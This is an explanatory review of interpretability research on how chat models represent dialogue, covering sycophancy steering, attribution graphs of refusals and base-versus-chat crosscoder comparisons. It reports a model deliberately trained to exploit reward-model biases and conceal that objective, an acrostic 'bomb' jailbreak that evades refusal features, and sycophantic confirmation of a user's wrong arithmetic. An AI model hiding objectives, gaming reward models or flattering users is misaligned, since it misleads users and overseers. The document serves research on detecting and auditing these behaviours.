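| Genuine agreement | 8.7 (0.4) | 4.1 (0.2) | 7.6 (2.2) |
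| Praise | 9.3 (0.4) | 3.9 (0.0) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The separation between praise and agreement is fairly convincing. Steering towards sycophantic agreement hardly increased praise, though it could easily have done so. The largest side effect, in Llama, is only about a fifth of the intended effect.

The test design makes the separation between the two kinds of agreement less certain. Before steering, the models accepted all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. Steering towards sycophantic agreement therefore couldn't increase genuine agreement, and steering away from genuine agreement couldn't reduce sycophantic agreement. A single direction for agreeing with the user would have produced the same results.

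On a harder set of questions about common misconceptions, the unsteered Qwen3-30B endorsed the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its replies, which left both behaviours more room to change. Steering either kind of agreement still changed that kind of agreement more than any other behaviour, by a factor of 4.5 for sycophantic agreement and 2.9 for genuine agreement. In conversations where users kept pressing a false belief for several turns, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, and steering towards genuine agreement 0.02 turns earlier. But the number of times the model changed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

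These results count against a single agreement direction, but the two kinds of agreement could still share a feature. Suppose the network has one feature for agreeing with the user and another for whether the answer is true. With agreement as the first coordinate and truth as the second, genuine agreement would be (1, 1) and sycophantic agreement (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, although both contain the same agreement feature. Adding (1, −1) would make the model more likely to accept false claims, while for true claims the two parts would cancel out. This explanation also fits the early layers, where the network may represent agreement before it represents whether the answer is true.

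Vennemeyer and colleagues say that the relation between sycophantic agreement and honesty is an open question. One could test the two-feature explanation by finding a truth direction in plain statements that involve no user, and then removing it. If the two kinds of agreement became indistinguishable, truth would account for the difference between them.

### Giving way under pushback

Even a single type of sycophancy can have different representations in different models. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving way on facts with giving way on opinions. In each conversation, the Assistant first corrected a false claim or stayed neutral about a strong opinion, and the user then pushed back with one of ten stock phrases. For each type of sycophancy in each model, the researchers collected 500 replies in which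 the Assistant gave way and 500 in which it didn't.

They trained a probe to detect giving way on one type and tested it on both. Each score below is an AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random reply that gives way above a random one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
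| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, the steering vectors for sycophancy about opinions and about facts had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked well on the other type. In Llama, the similarity was −0.11. Llama's opinion vector could change how often the model gave way on opinions by 59 percentage points, but its fact vector could change this by only 19. So whether the two behaviours share a direction depends on the model, and results from Llama may not hold for Claude. Baez and colleagues warn that the two sets of conversations may differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy, despite their controls for topic, length and phrasing.

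A probe trained on both types scored 0.92 on each in Llama, even though the separate directions were nearly perpendicular. So a working "sycophancy vector" isn't evidence of a single mechanism. Suppose half the sycophantic examples contain only praise and half only false agreement, and each behaviour adds 4 units along its own direction. The average difference from ordinary replies is then 2 units along each direction, so adding it increases both behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues give a similar explanation for why earlier studies could steer sycophancy as though it were a single behaviour.

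Mixing the directions also works less well in practice. When Baez and colleagues steered Llama with a combined vector, the lowest rates of giving way they achieved without too many unclear replies were 11% on facts and 14% on opinions. Using the two vectors with separate strengths lowered these rates to 9% and 7%.

### Dictionary features for being addressed

The experiments described so far used probes. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) used dictionary features to look for the network's recognition that it is speaking to someone, which might come before sycophancy. They studied three cues: the chat format the model was trained on, an instruction to respond to a person instead of continuing a text, and a user who writes "I think" instead of "my friend thinks".

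For each cue, the researchers ran Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of texts with the same content, one with the cue and one without. They picked the SAE feature whose activity rose most with the cue and the one whose activity fell most. To choose a layer, they removed each candidate direction from the network and tested whether the model got worse at identifying who was speaking to whom in a group conversation.

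Adding one feature at a time changed several kinds of sycophancy. The table gives scores for the two features with the largest effects, both from the instruction cue. The "Respond" feature was more active when the instruction asked for a response to a person, and the "Write" feature was more active when it asked for a text.

| Measure | Gemma, unsteered | Gemma, "Respond" | Gemma, "Write" | Llama, unsteered | Llama, "Respond" | Llama, "Write" |
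|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Validates a user who behaved badly | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Accepts the assumptions in a user's statement | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Turns before first changing position in a debate | 3.18 | 2.39 | 3.76 | 2.77 | 2.17 | 3.46 |

Across all three cues, 112 of 120 comparisons in the chat models changed significantly in the expected direction, compared with only 4 of 64 in the base models. Steering with random features at the same strength had no such effect. The researchers limited the steering so that accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 5%. They found no meaningful loss of conversational quality or instruction-following when they reduced sycophancy.

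Sun and colleagues provide some of the better evidence for a link between features about dialogue and sycophancy. They also tested whether one feature influences another, which bears more directly on whether the features form a subsystem. When they removed an addressee feature from Llama's chat model, a separate sycophancy feature lost all its activity on moral dilemmas and 98% on factual questions. In Gemma, its activity fell by 74% on the dilemmas but rose by 11% on the factual questions. Removing an unrelated feature of similar strength would help show how much of the effect is specific to being addressed.

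The features may also represent a conversational style more than a person being addressed. The instruction cue compares replying to someone with writing a text, and a chatty reply is likely to be more sympathetic than an essay. There is also no single addressee direction, since the directions for the different cues were nearly perpendicular, although two cues shared one feature in Llama.

Sun and colleagues trained two Gemma base models with "John" in place of "user" to test whether sycophancy depends on that label. The models were about as sycophantic towards five other names as towards John, so a feature tied to one label is unlikely to explain the sycophancy. But every name appeared in the user's usual position, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when John is talking to another person in a story.

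It is also unclear whether SAE features are the best tool for steering. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, AxBench, in which subtracting averages worked better than SAEs, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims in its full title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. For flattery, the evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the dictionary feature over a direction built from a few examples.

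### The soup bar again

Business plans are a realistic case. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, Anthropic's system card mentions models praising terrible business ideas as one of the problems that motivated its sycophancy test. The table illustrates which directions one might expect to respond to the soup bar plan. Nobody has tested all of these directions in one model.

| What the Assistant does | Direction likely to respond | Where researchers found it |
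|---|---|---|
| Calls the user a brilliant entrepreneur | Praise | Qwen3, Llama 3.1, and as a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Agrees that the bar will make a profit | Sycophantic agreement, if the model can work out the loss | Qwen3, Llama 3.1 |
| Withdraws its correction when the user objects | Giving way on facts | Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 |
| Drops its neutrality and agrees that soup is the best fast food | Giving way on opinions, almost the same direction in Gemma | Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 |
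| Admires the user's courage and barely mentions the loss | "Loving" | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The feature for responding to a person might be active in all five cases. The user's claim to be an expert is harder to match to one of these directions, because none of them comes from comparing experts with beginners. Twenty years of experience is a reason to trust someone about restaurants, so the network might give the claim more weight through ordinary reasoning about sources. It might also defer because the expert is the user. Attributing the plan and the experience to the user's aunt would help distinguish these explanations.

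### What separate steering can establish

If researchers can increase praise without changing agreement, the two behaviours don't depend entirely on the same direction at the layer they steered, though they could still share earlier steps. In Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement seem to start from a common signal and separate later.

Three of these studies include Llama-3.1-8B's chat model, so their findings can be compared. The model has separate directions for praise and agreement, and for giving way on facts and giving way on opinions. Yet one feature for responding to a person affects both giving way and validation. These findings are compatible if recognising an addressee makes several behaviours more likely, and the network produces them in different ways. That would resemble a small core drawing on general features, although Sun and colleagues didn't measure direct praise, and the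 several addressee directions they found don't look like one core.

Finding separate directions for praise and agreement also doesn't show that either behaviour is specific to users. To test this, researchers could steer a model along the praise direction while it writes a play in which a courtier and a king disagree. If the courtier's flattery increases about as much as the Assistant's does in a chat, the direction is general-purpose.

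## Tracing causes with attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps what activates a feature on a single prompt and which other features it then raises or lowers. Steering reveals little about these influences in ordinary conversations. Researchers can use the graphs to check whether features about dialogue mostly influence one another or mostly interact with features for other subjects.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the richest source of attribution graphs. It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

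### Building a graph

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes the vector at each position with many neurons. Tracing causes through an MLP with SAE features is difficult because each feature usually combines many neurons, and every neuron responds nonlinearly. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored an alternative, the transcoder. Like an SAE, it has only a few features active at a time, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of rebuilding the vector it reads. Its features can therefore stand in for the MLP's computation.

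Anthropic uses cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. A feature at layer *k* reads the residual stream there, x(k), and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The activations at layer *k* are

a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) x(k))

and the predicted MLP output at layer *m* is

ŷ(m) = D(1→m) a(1) + D(2→m) a(2) + … + D(m→m) a(m)

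E(k) contains the encoder weights for layer *k*, and D(k→m) contains the weights with which that layer's features write to layer *m*. JumpReLU keeps any value above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus a sparsity penalty, which for each feature is λ tanh(c‖d‖a). Here *a* is the feature's activation, *d* is all its decoder vectors concatenated, and *c* is a constant. Because tanh levels off, the penalty barely increases when an already strongly active feature becomes stronger, unlike the SAE penalty in the first section.

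The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Replacing the model's MLPs with these features gives a replacement model that only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts.

To make the copy produce exactly the original model's output on a given prompt, the researchers add the remaining prediction errors back in as "error nodes". They also fix the attention patterns and the normalisation (a rescaling step) at the values they had in the original model on that prompt. The copy may still compute the output in a different way.

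Fixing these parts makes the influence of one feature on another linear. For a source *s* and a target *t*, it is

Aₛₜ = aₛ wₛₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ is the strength of all the connections between them on this prompt. Adding up a feature's incoming influences gives its total input, and the feature is active if this exceeds its threshold. The table applies this to a feature for being unable to answer, with a threshold of 1. The numbers are made up, and for simplicity the weights are the same for both prompts. In one prompt, a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. In the other, the user asks about Michael Batkin, who doesn't exist.

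| Source | Batkin: activation × weight | Jordan: activation × weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human/Assistant format | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 |
| Unknown name | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Known entity | 0 × −0.9 = 0 | 2 × −0.9 = −1.8 |
| Error node | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total input | 3.0 | 0.2 |

The feature is active for Batkin and inactive for Jordan.

A real graph is far larger. About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of influences. A pruning algorithm removes those that contribute little to the output. It typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers label the features and group similar ones by hand.

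An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by intervening on that model. For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

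Lindsey and colleagues choose their labels and groups before measuring an intervention's effects. Some changes in other features will still agree with the graph because of how the intervention works, so the researchers consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence.

### Declining to answer by default

In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with a made-up answer, pickleball. When a user asked in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no record of him.

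In the graph for this apology, sport features promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features are active when the Assistant questions a user's premise or lacks the information to reply. They receive direct input from features that are active on Human/Assistant prompts in general, so declining seems to be the default in a chat. Features for unfamiliar names add to this input.

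A familiar name overrides the default. Features for Michael Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" and "unknown name" features were at most a tenth as active on the Jordan prompt as on the Batkin prompt. When the researchers strongly activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, chess became Claude's most likely answer, with a probability of 51%.

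The opposite intervention, activating the "unknown name" features, didn't make Claude decline the Jordan question. The interventions also needed strengths well above the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The same features help explain a real error. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because his name is familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited the "known answer" features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

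The pickleball comparison suggests that the default depends on the chat format, but the prompts also differ in that one is a question and the other an unfinished sentence. The role test here would be to have a quiz host ask a contestant about Batkin and check whether the "can't answer" features are just as active.

Playing a character can also lead a model to say "I don't know" when the Assistant would normally know the answer. In the August issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a series of informal research notes, Isaac Kauvar describes telling Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asking for the square root of 27. Claude replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It gave the correct answer, 3√3, when it had no role or was told it was a graduate student.

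In the graph, the words "preschool student" lead to features for young children, then to features for a child speaking and for the Assistant playing a role on request. These last features and one for hard problems promote "I don't know". The hard-problem feature is also active for the graduate student, so it isn't enough on its own to prevent an answer. Strengthening just one of the role-play features made Claude claim to be five years old when asked its age. Kauvar presents this as a single case study, but it shows that features for a character and for the Assistant can contribute to the same reply.

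### From a harmful request to a refusal

Refusals provide clearer evidence that chat training creates features specific to dialogue. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Claude refused. Because its refusals usually begin with "I apologize", the researchers traced the causes of the word "I".

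Features for the cleaning products activate features for the danger of mixing them. The danger features, together with features for the Human/Assistant format, activate a "harmful request" group. This leads to a group for "the Assistant should refuse" and then to features that promote "I". The format and refusal features normally suppress another group, for the Assistant warning the user, which would promote a different reply.

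| Features removed | Claude's reply |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing bleach and ammonia | Writes the advertisement, but eventually adds a warning |
| Harmful request | Writes something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Human/Assistant format | Immediately warns the user |

Removing the format features replaced the refusal with the warning. The network still represented the danger, and the format features influenced what the Assistant did about it. If they had only helped Claude recognise danger, removing them should have weakened the warning.

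The researchers then used estimates of how strongly features influence one another across many texts, not just in this prompt. The features that feed into "harmful request" include ones for assassination, criminals and blackmail, which aren't specific to conversations with an assistant. The "harmful request" features are active on many kinds of harm, typically when a human makes an inappropriate request in a Human/Assistant transcript. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the network learns about separate kinds of harm before chat training, and that chat training then connects them to a more general feature for harmful requests.

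Dictionaries trained without chat data contained very few refusal features, which supports the concern that Anthropic's 2024 catalogue missed features specific to dialogue.

In graphs for 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features consistently contributed to refusals and had strong connections to one another. This is the closest the study comes to showing a subsystem. But the researchers selected the features for their effect on refusals and don't report how the connections within the group compare with those to the rest of the dictionary. The features also form several loose groups by meaning, so they may not work as a single unit.

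A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, shows that "harmful request" features depend on more than the user's words. The user spelled out "bomb" with the first letters of four words and asked how to make one. Claude put the letters together one by one, and the features for a harmful request were at most weakly active even after it had written the word. They became strongly active only after the Assistant had restated the request in its reply. Activating a feature for making a bomb as soon as Claude wrote the word could make it refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general raised the probability of refusal to no more than 6%.

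### A sum worked backwards

A user can also influence a reply through features unrelated to dialogue. In one experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, a user asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and claimed to have got 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

Claude can't calculate this cosine directly. According to the graph for the digit 8, Claude worked backwards from the user's answer. A feature for the suggested 4 combined with features for dividing by 5 to activate a feature for "4/5 = 0.8", which promoted "8". Inhibiting the features for 4, 5 or the division moved the model away from 0.8. When the user suggested 1, 2 or 3 instead, Claude gave the cosine as about 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6.

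The researchers compared this with an easier problem that replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64. Claude calculated the root correctly and reached 4 whatever the user suggested. It therefore used the hint only when it couldn't do the calculation.

This behavior looks like the sycophantic agreement in the previous section, but all the features in the simplified graph concern arithmetic. The researchers suspect that features for sycophancy or for using hints make the network attend to the user's answer. Their graphs can't show this because they treat attention patterns as fixed, so they leave out the part of the process most likely to involve a feature about the user. One could look for such a feature by changing the prompt so that the answer comes from a textbook instead of the user, then comparing how strongly the network attends to the answer in each case.

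### A model with a hidden objective

The graphs can also show how training ties a concept to the Assistant. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective for a companion study on auditing. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which are networks that score a chat model's replies during training. Lindsey and colleagues describe how they made it:

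1. They invented an Oxford University study that had found strange biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They trained Claude on fictional documents about this study, which weren't in the format of a chat.
2. They trained it on conversations to act on some of these biases, leaving the others out.
3. During this training, they penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it kept its objective secret when asked.

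The model also began to act on the biases left out of the second step. For example, it added rhyming verses about the poem it had just written, although nobody had trained it to do so. This suggests that it had learned a general strategy for getting high scores from reward models instead of separate habits.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using ordinary text and the fictional documents but no chats. One feature represented the reward-model biases. In ordinary text, it was active almost only in passages about the Oxford study or the biases. But it was active on all 100 short messages that the researchers put in the Human/Assistant format, whatever their subject. Without the format, it was active on only one of them, a request for a poem. Five related features were active on 19% to 100% of the formatted messages and at most 3% of the unformatted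 ones.

In the graphs, these features receive their main input from features for the Human/Assistant format and for AI. They then combine with features for the subject to produce the biased behaviour. The table shows how inhibiting these features changed three behaviours. The last two behaviours are possible endings to a reply about law schools.

| Behaviour | In the chat training? | Normal probability | With bias features inhibited |
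|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a verse about its own poem | No | 48% | 12% |
| Tells the user to call 9-1-1 if they witness a crime | No | 42% | 6% |
| Encourages the user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |

The chocolate bias, which was part of the chat training, depended less on these features. When a user asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed a little, but features for recipes and herbs promoted the word more strongly. Training had apparently strengthened a direct habit of suggesting chocolate as well as the general strategy. Strong steering against the bias features still changed the answer to "Vegetables".

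This is good evidence that training can make a concept from ordinary documents a permanent part of how the network represents the Assistant. A label based only on ordinary text, such as "articles about reward-model biases", would not have shown this. The researchers suggest auditing models by looking for other features tied to the format in this way. Later pre-release audits have used dictionaries for related purposes.

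The experiment is limited as evidence about production models. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained this model to have an unusual objective, so Claude may have no comparable features. The control messages also had no speaker labels, so the feature might respond to any two labelled speakers.

### Missing and misleading parts

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. The researchers present their findings as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as estimates of how common those mechanisms are. Each graph explains one output token on one prompt, and they hadn't applied the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, so the graphs can't show whether a feature about the user persists through a long conversation.

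Even the successful graphs contain significant influence from error nodes, which have no interpretable meaning. Researchers can't easily trace what feeds into these nodes, so some influence between dialogue features could be hidden there. Grouping features by hand is also subjective, and understanding one graph can take over an hour. The graphs don't normally show why a feature is inactive, so the researchers compared two similar prompts to find out how familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features.

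The transcoder can also misrepresent how a model reaches its answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logic model whose real workings are known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of short, direct routes that produced the same behaviour, and common sparsity penalties encouraged the change. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary. If the same happens in Claude, the apparently direct influence of the chat format on the "can't answer" features could in fact pass through a longer chain, possibly including features unrelated to dialogue.

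Others have taken up the method since 2025. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode have collaborated to replicate and extend it. But the original version leaves out attention, which also matters for refusals. In the jailbreak, Claude started to refuse only when it began a new sentence. When the researchers set the features for new sentences to zero, Claude refused more directly if they held attention fixed, but continued to comply if attention could change. These features therefore affected refusal largely through attention, which the graph omits.

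### Stated harmful intent and attention

A later experiment shows what this missing part can contain. In the November issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When the researchers preceded each question with a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, the model answered 62 correctly (48.1%).

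The researchers first used a "correct answer" feature from a crosscoder to test whether the statement changed which answer the network represented as correct. A harmful statement weakened the feature, but in about 93% of cases it was still stronger on the correct option than on the wrong one, so the network usually retained the information needed to answer correctly.

They then examined the attention heads, which compare a query from the current token with the keys of earlier tokens. Features can contribute to both queries and keys. Normally, a feature for needing to choose an answer contributes to the query and matches the "correct answer" feature in the correct option's key. The head then attends to that option and copies its letter to the current token.

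After a harmful statement, this match remained, but a second interaction counteracted it. A feature the researchers call "refuse and redirect" contributed to the query, and "harm detection" features contributed to the keys. Together they lowered attention to the correct option, presumably because the correct answer would also help the user do harm. The strength of this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. "Refuse and redirect" had almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" feature. Steering against "refuse and redirect" restored most of the lost accuracy.

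Across a broad collection of texts, the "refuse and redirect" feature is active when the model detects harm in a user's request and offers an alternative. It also lowers attention to a feature for users listing medical symptoms, whom Claude typically advises to see a doctor. So "refuse and redirect" seems to represent a way of responding to a user, while the features for correct answers and harmful phrases may be general-purpose.

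The base model answered all 129 questions correctly even after the harmful statements. Chat training must therefore have contributed to the behaviour, but the researchers don't know whether it created the mechanism or extended one that already existed. An accuracy of 48.1% is close to guessing, which fits their description of muddled attention and doesn't show that Claude deliberately chooses wrong answers. Anthropic asks readers to treat findings in this series like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

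### Which way the influence runs

The table sorts the main features in these cases by how the researchers describe them.

| Case | Specific to dialogue with an assistant | General |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar name | Chat format, "can't answer", "known answer" | Names, sport, Michael Jordan |
| Preschool student | The Assistant playing a role on request | Young children, a child speaking, hard problems |
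| Bleach and ammonia | Chat format, "harmful request", refusal, warning the user | Cleaning products, the danger of mixing them |
| Backwards sum | None visible | Numbers, division |
| Hidden objective | Chat format, and the bias features after chat training | Poetry, law, voting, recipes |
| Stated harmful intent | "Refuse and redirect" | Correct answers, needing to choose an answer, harmful phrases |

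The compromise, a small core of features, looks more promising than either purely scattered features or a self-contained subsystem. In three of the cases, features for the chat format influence several later groups, as one would expect from such a core. Purely scattered features don't fit the pattern well, because Claude has features for harmful requests and refusals that seem largely specific to talking with a user. A self-contained subsystem doesn't fit well either, because almost every route depends on features for the subject.

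However, some of this pattern follows from how the network works. Influence runs only towards later layers, and features that recognise the labels "Human" and "Assistant" can become active early, so they would appear to influence other features far more than other features influence them. The same would be true of a feature that recognises French text or Python code.

The researchers also don't report whether the same few format features appear in every case, which the stricter definition of a core requires. They don't run the role test by comparing the Human/Assistant format with a conversation between two people.

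## Comparing models before and after chat training

Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku contain features for harmful requests and refusals, but they can't show when the network acquired them. To study what chat training adds, researchers compare models before and after it, mostly using open-weight models. If chat training builds a dedicated subsystem for talking with users, the chat model should have features that the base model lacks. The two models should have nearly the same features if chat training mostly reuses existing ones.

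The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effects of chat training, because base models also learn from dialogue in novels and, increasingly, from chatbot transcripts. A feature for talking with an AI could exist before chat training starts. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) attribute some unusual results for Qwen2.5 to the large amount of conversation data in its base training.

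### How a crosscoder compares two models

Training a separate SAE on each model and matching the features would be unreliable, since even two dictionaries for the same model can divide up a concept differently. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training one dictionary on both models. The crosscoder reads the vectors h(base) and h(chat) that the two models produce for the same token, and computes a single activation for each feature *j*:

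fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ(base) · h(base) + eⱼ(chat) · h(chat) + aⱼ)

It then rebuilds each model's vector with that model's own set of directions:

ĥ(base) = b(base) + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base)

ĥ(chat) = b(chat) + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(chat)

If only the chat model uses a feature, training should shrink dⱼ(base) to almost nothing. The usual measure of this compares the lengths of the two directions:

Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖dⱼ(chat)‖ − ‖dⱼ(base)‖) / max(‖dⱼ(chat)‖, ‖dⱼ(base)‖)]

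In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) score each feature by comparing the lengths of its decoder vectors in the chat and base models. Equal lengths give a score of 0.5, while a length of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model gives 0.95. They call a feature "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9 and "shared" if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

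The original crosscoder can label a shared feature as chat-only because its sparsity penalty, λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖), causes two problems.

The first is shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds 4 units to the chat model's vector but 0.2 units to the base model's, and λ is 0.5. Including the base model's part would reduce the squared error by 0.04 but add 0.1 to the penalty. Training therefore sets dⱼ(base) to zero, and the feature looks new even though the base model has a weak version of it.

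The second problem, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. One shared feature with an activation of 3 and a direction of length 1 for each model has a penalty of 6λ. The crosscoder could instead learn one feature for the base model and another for the chat model, each with an activation of 3 and one direction of length 1. The total penalty is again 6λ and the reconstruction is identical, so the training loss does not favor the shared feature.

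Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations across a batch of text. Splitting a shared concept into two features now uses up two of those activations, and the rule doesn't penalise the length of a direction. They also checked each supposedly new feature by finding the multiple of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations, and dividing it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

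The table gives the number of chat-only features for three pairs of models. A feature counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Chat model | Original penalty | Of these, false | BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |

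Of the 73,728 features in the Gemma dictionary, fewer than 0.2% are chat-only after the correction, and about 85% are shared. The chat-only count depends on the definition. Counting features with a ratio below 0.2 gives 301 in the BatchTopK dictionary and 13 in the original. The correction therefore removes false chat-only features and finds more of the real ones.

BatchTopK may still miss some chat-only features because it favours shared ones. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, takes priority over a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried setting a separate limit on active features for each model. This produced more chat-only features, but the number that passed their checks did not increase.

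*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) provides some evidence that the problem matters. It tests several methods on ten models fine-tuned to have a narrow new behaviour. BatchTopK crosscoders found a feature that explained the behaviour in four or five of the ten, depending on how many features could be active. A crosscoder that reserves some capacity for unshared features succeeded on all ten. Chat training is much broader than this fine-tuning, so its effects should be easier to find, but 134 is still better read as a lower estimate.

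### The new features in Gemma

Minder and colleagues compared the models at the middle layer, using a crosscoder trained on both web text and real chats. They describe 15 of the chat-only features. The table lists ten of them, with the percentage of each feature's activations that fall on template tokens, the formatting that marks speakers and turn boundaries.

| Feature | Active when | On template tokens |
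|---|---|---|
| 2138 | The user asks about personal experiences, feelings or preferences | 27.5% |
| 14350 | The user states something false | 16.0% |
| 62019 | The user states something false | 47.5% |
| 58070 | The user leaves out necessary information | 24.8% |
| 70149 | The user asks for harmful instructions | 27.0% |
| 6583 | The model has no access to the information requested | 38.7% |
| 69447 | The user asks for a reply of a certain length | 39.8% |
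| 50586 | Someone has made a joke | 68.3% |
| 4622 | The user asks for detail | 93.3% |
| 38009 | The model has just refused | 96.6% |

Almost all of these 15 features concern dialogue. They describe what the user has asked for or what the reply needs, but none describes who the user is or how the user feels. The features for false statements and missing information might be useful for studying sycophancy, since the Assistant has to detect an error before it can correct it or go along with it.

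Feature 2138 comes closest to representing the Assistant as a conversation partner. Its activation reached 57.1 when a user asked Gemma, "When were you scared?", but only 15.7 for "When are people scared?" This shows that it responds to questions about the person or thing addressed, but not that the addressee must be an AI, because an interviewer could ask a firefighter the same question.

Steering confirmed that two of the refusal features do different things. When a user asked how to make cheese, strengthening feature 70149 made Gemma say it couldn't provide instructions for such a complex process, while strengthening a feature for stereotypes made it warn the user about harmful generalisations. In both cases, Gemma then discussed cheese-making anyway.

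About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens. To find out how much these tokens matter, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at the middle layer, changed some of them, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own.

On the second to tenth tokens of the reply, adding the top half of 3,176 features ranked by Δ closed 50% of the gap between the hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, while adding the bottom half closed only 6%. Taking the chat model's activations only at template tokens brought the hybrid's predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the top half did. Much of what distinguishes the chat model is therefore in place before the reply begins.

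This concentration has a simpler explanation than a subsystem. The base model's training data presumably contained few or no examples of Gemma's turn markers, so chat training had to give those tokens new representations regardless of what the model learned about users.

The dictionary also leaves a lot out. Using all its features closed 78% of the gap at the start of the reply but only 59% over the whole reply. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct was at least as informative as those features. If the network has a lasting representation of the user, it could be in that part.

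### Old features in new places

A chat-only feature may be a direction the base model already uses in other contexts. Suppose the base model has a direction for declining a request and activates it when a shopkeeper in a novel turns a customer away. Chat training could make the network activate the same direction when a user asks for a bomb recipe. The base model doesn't activate it on that request, so a test limited to such cases would classify the direction as new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate newly learned features from old ones that are now active in different contexts.

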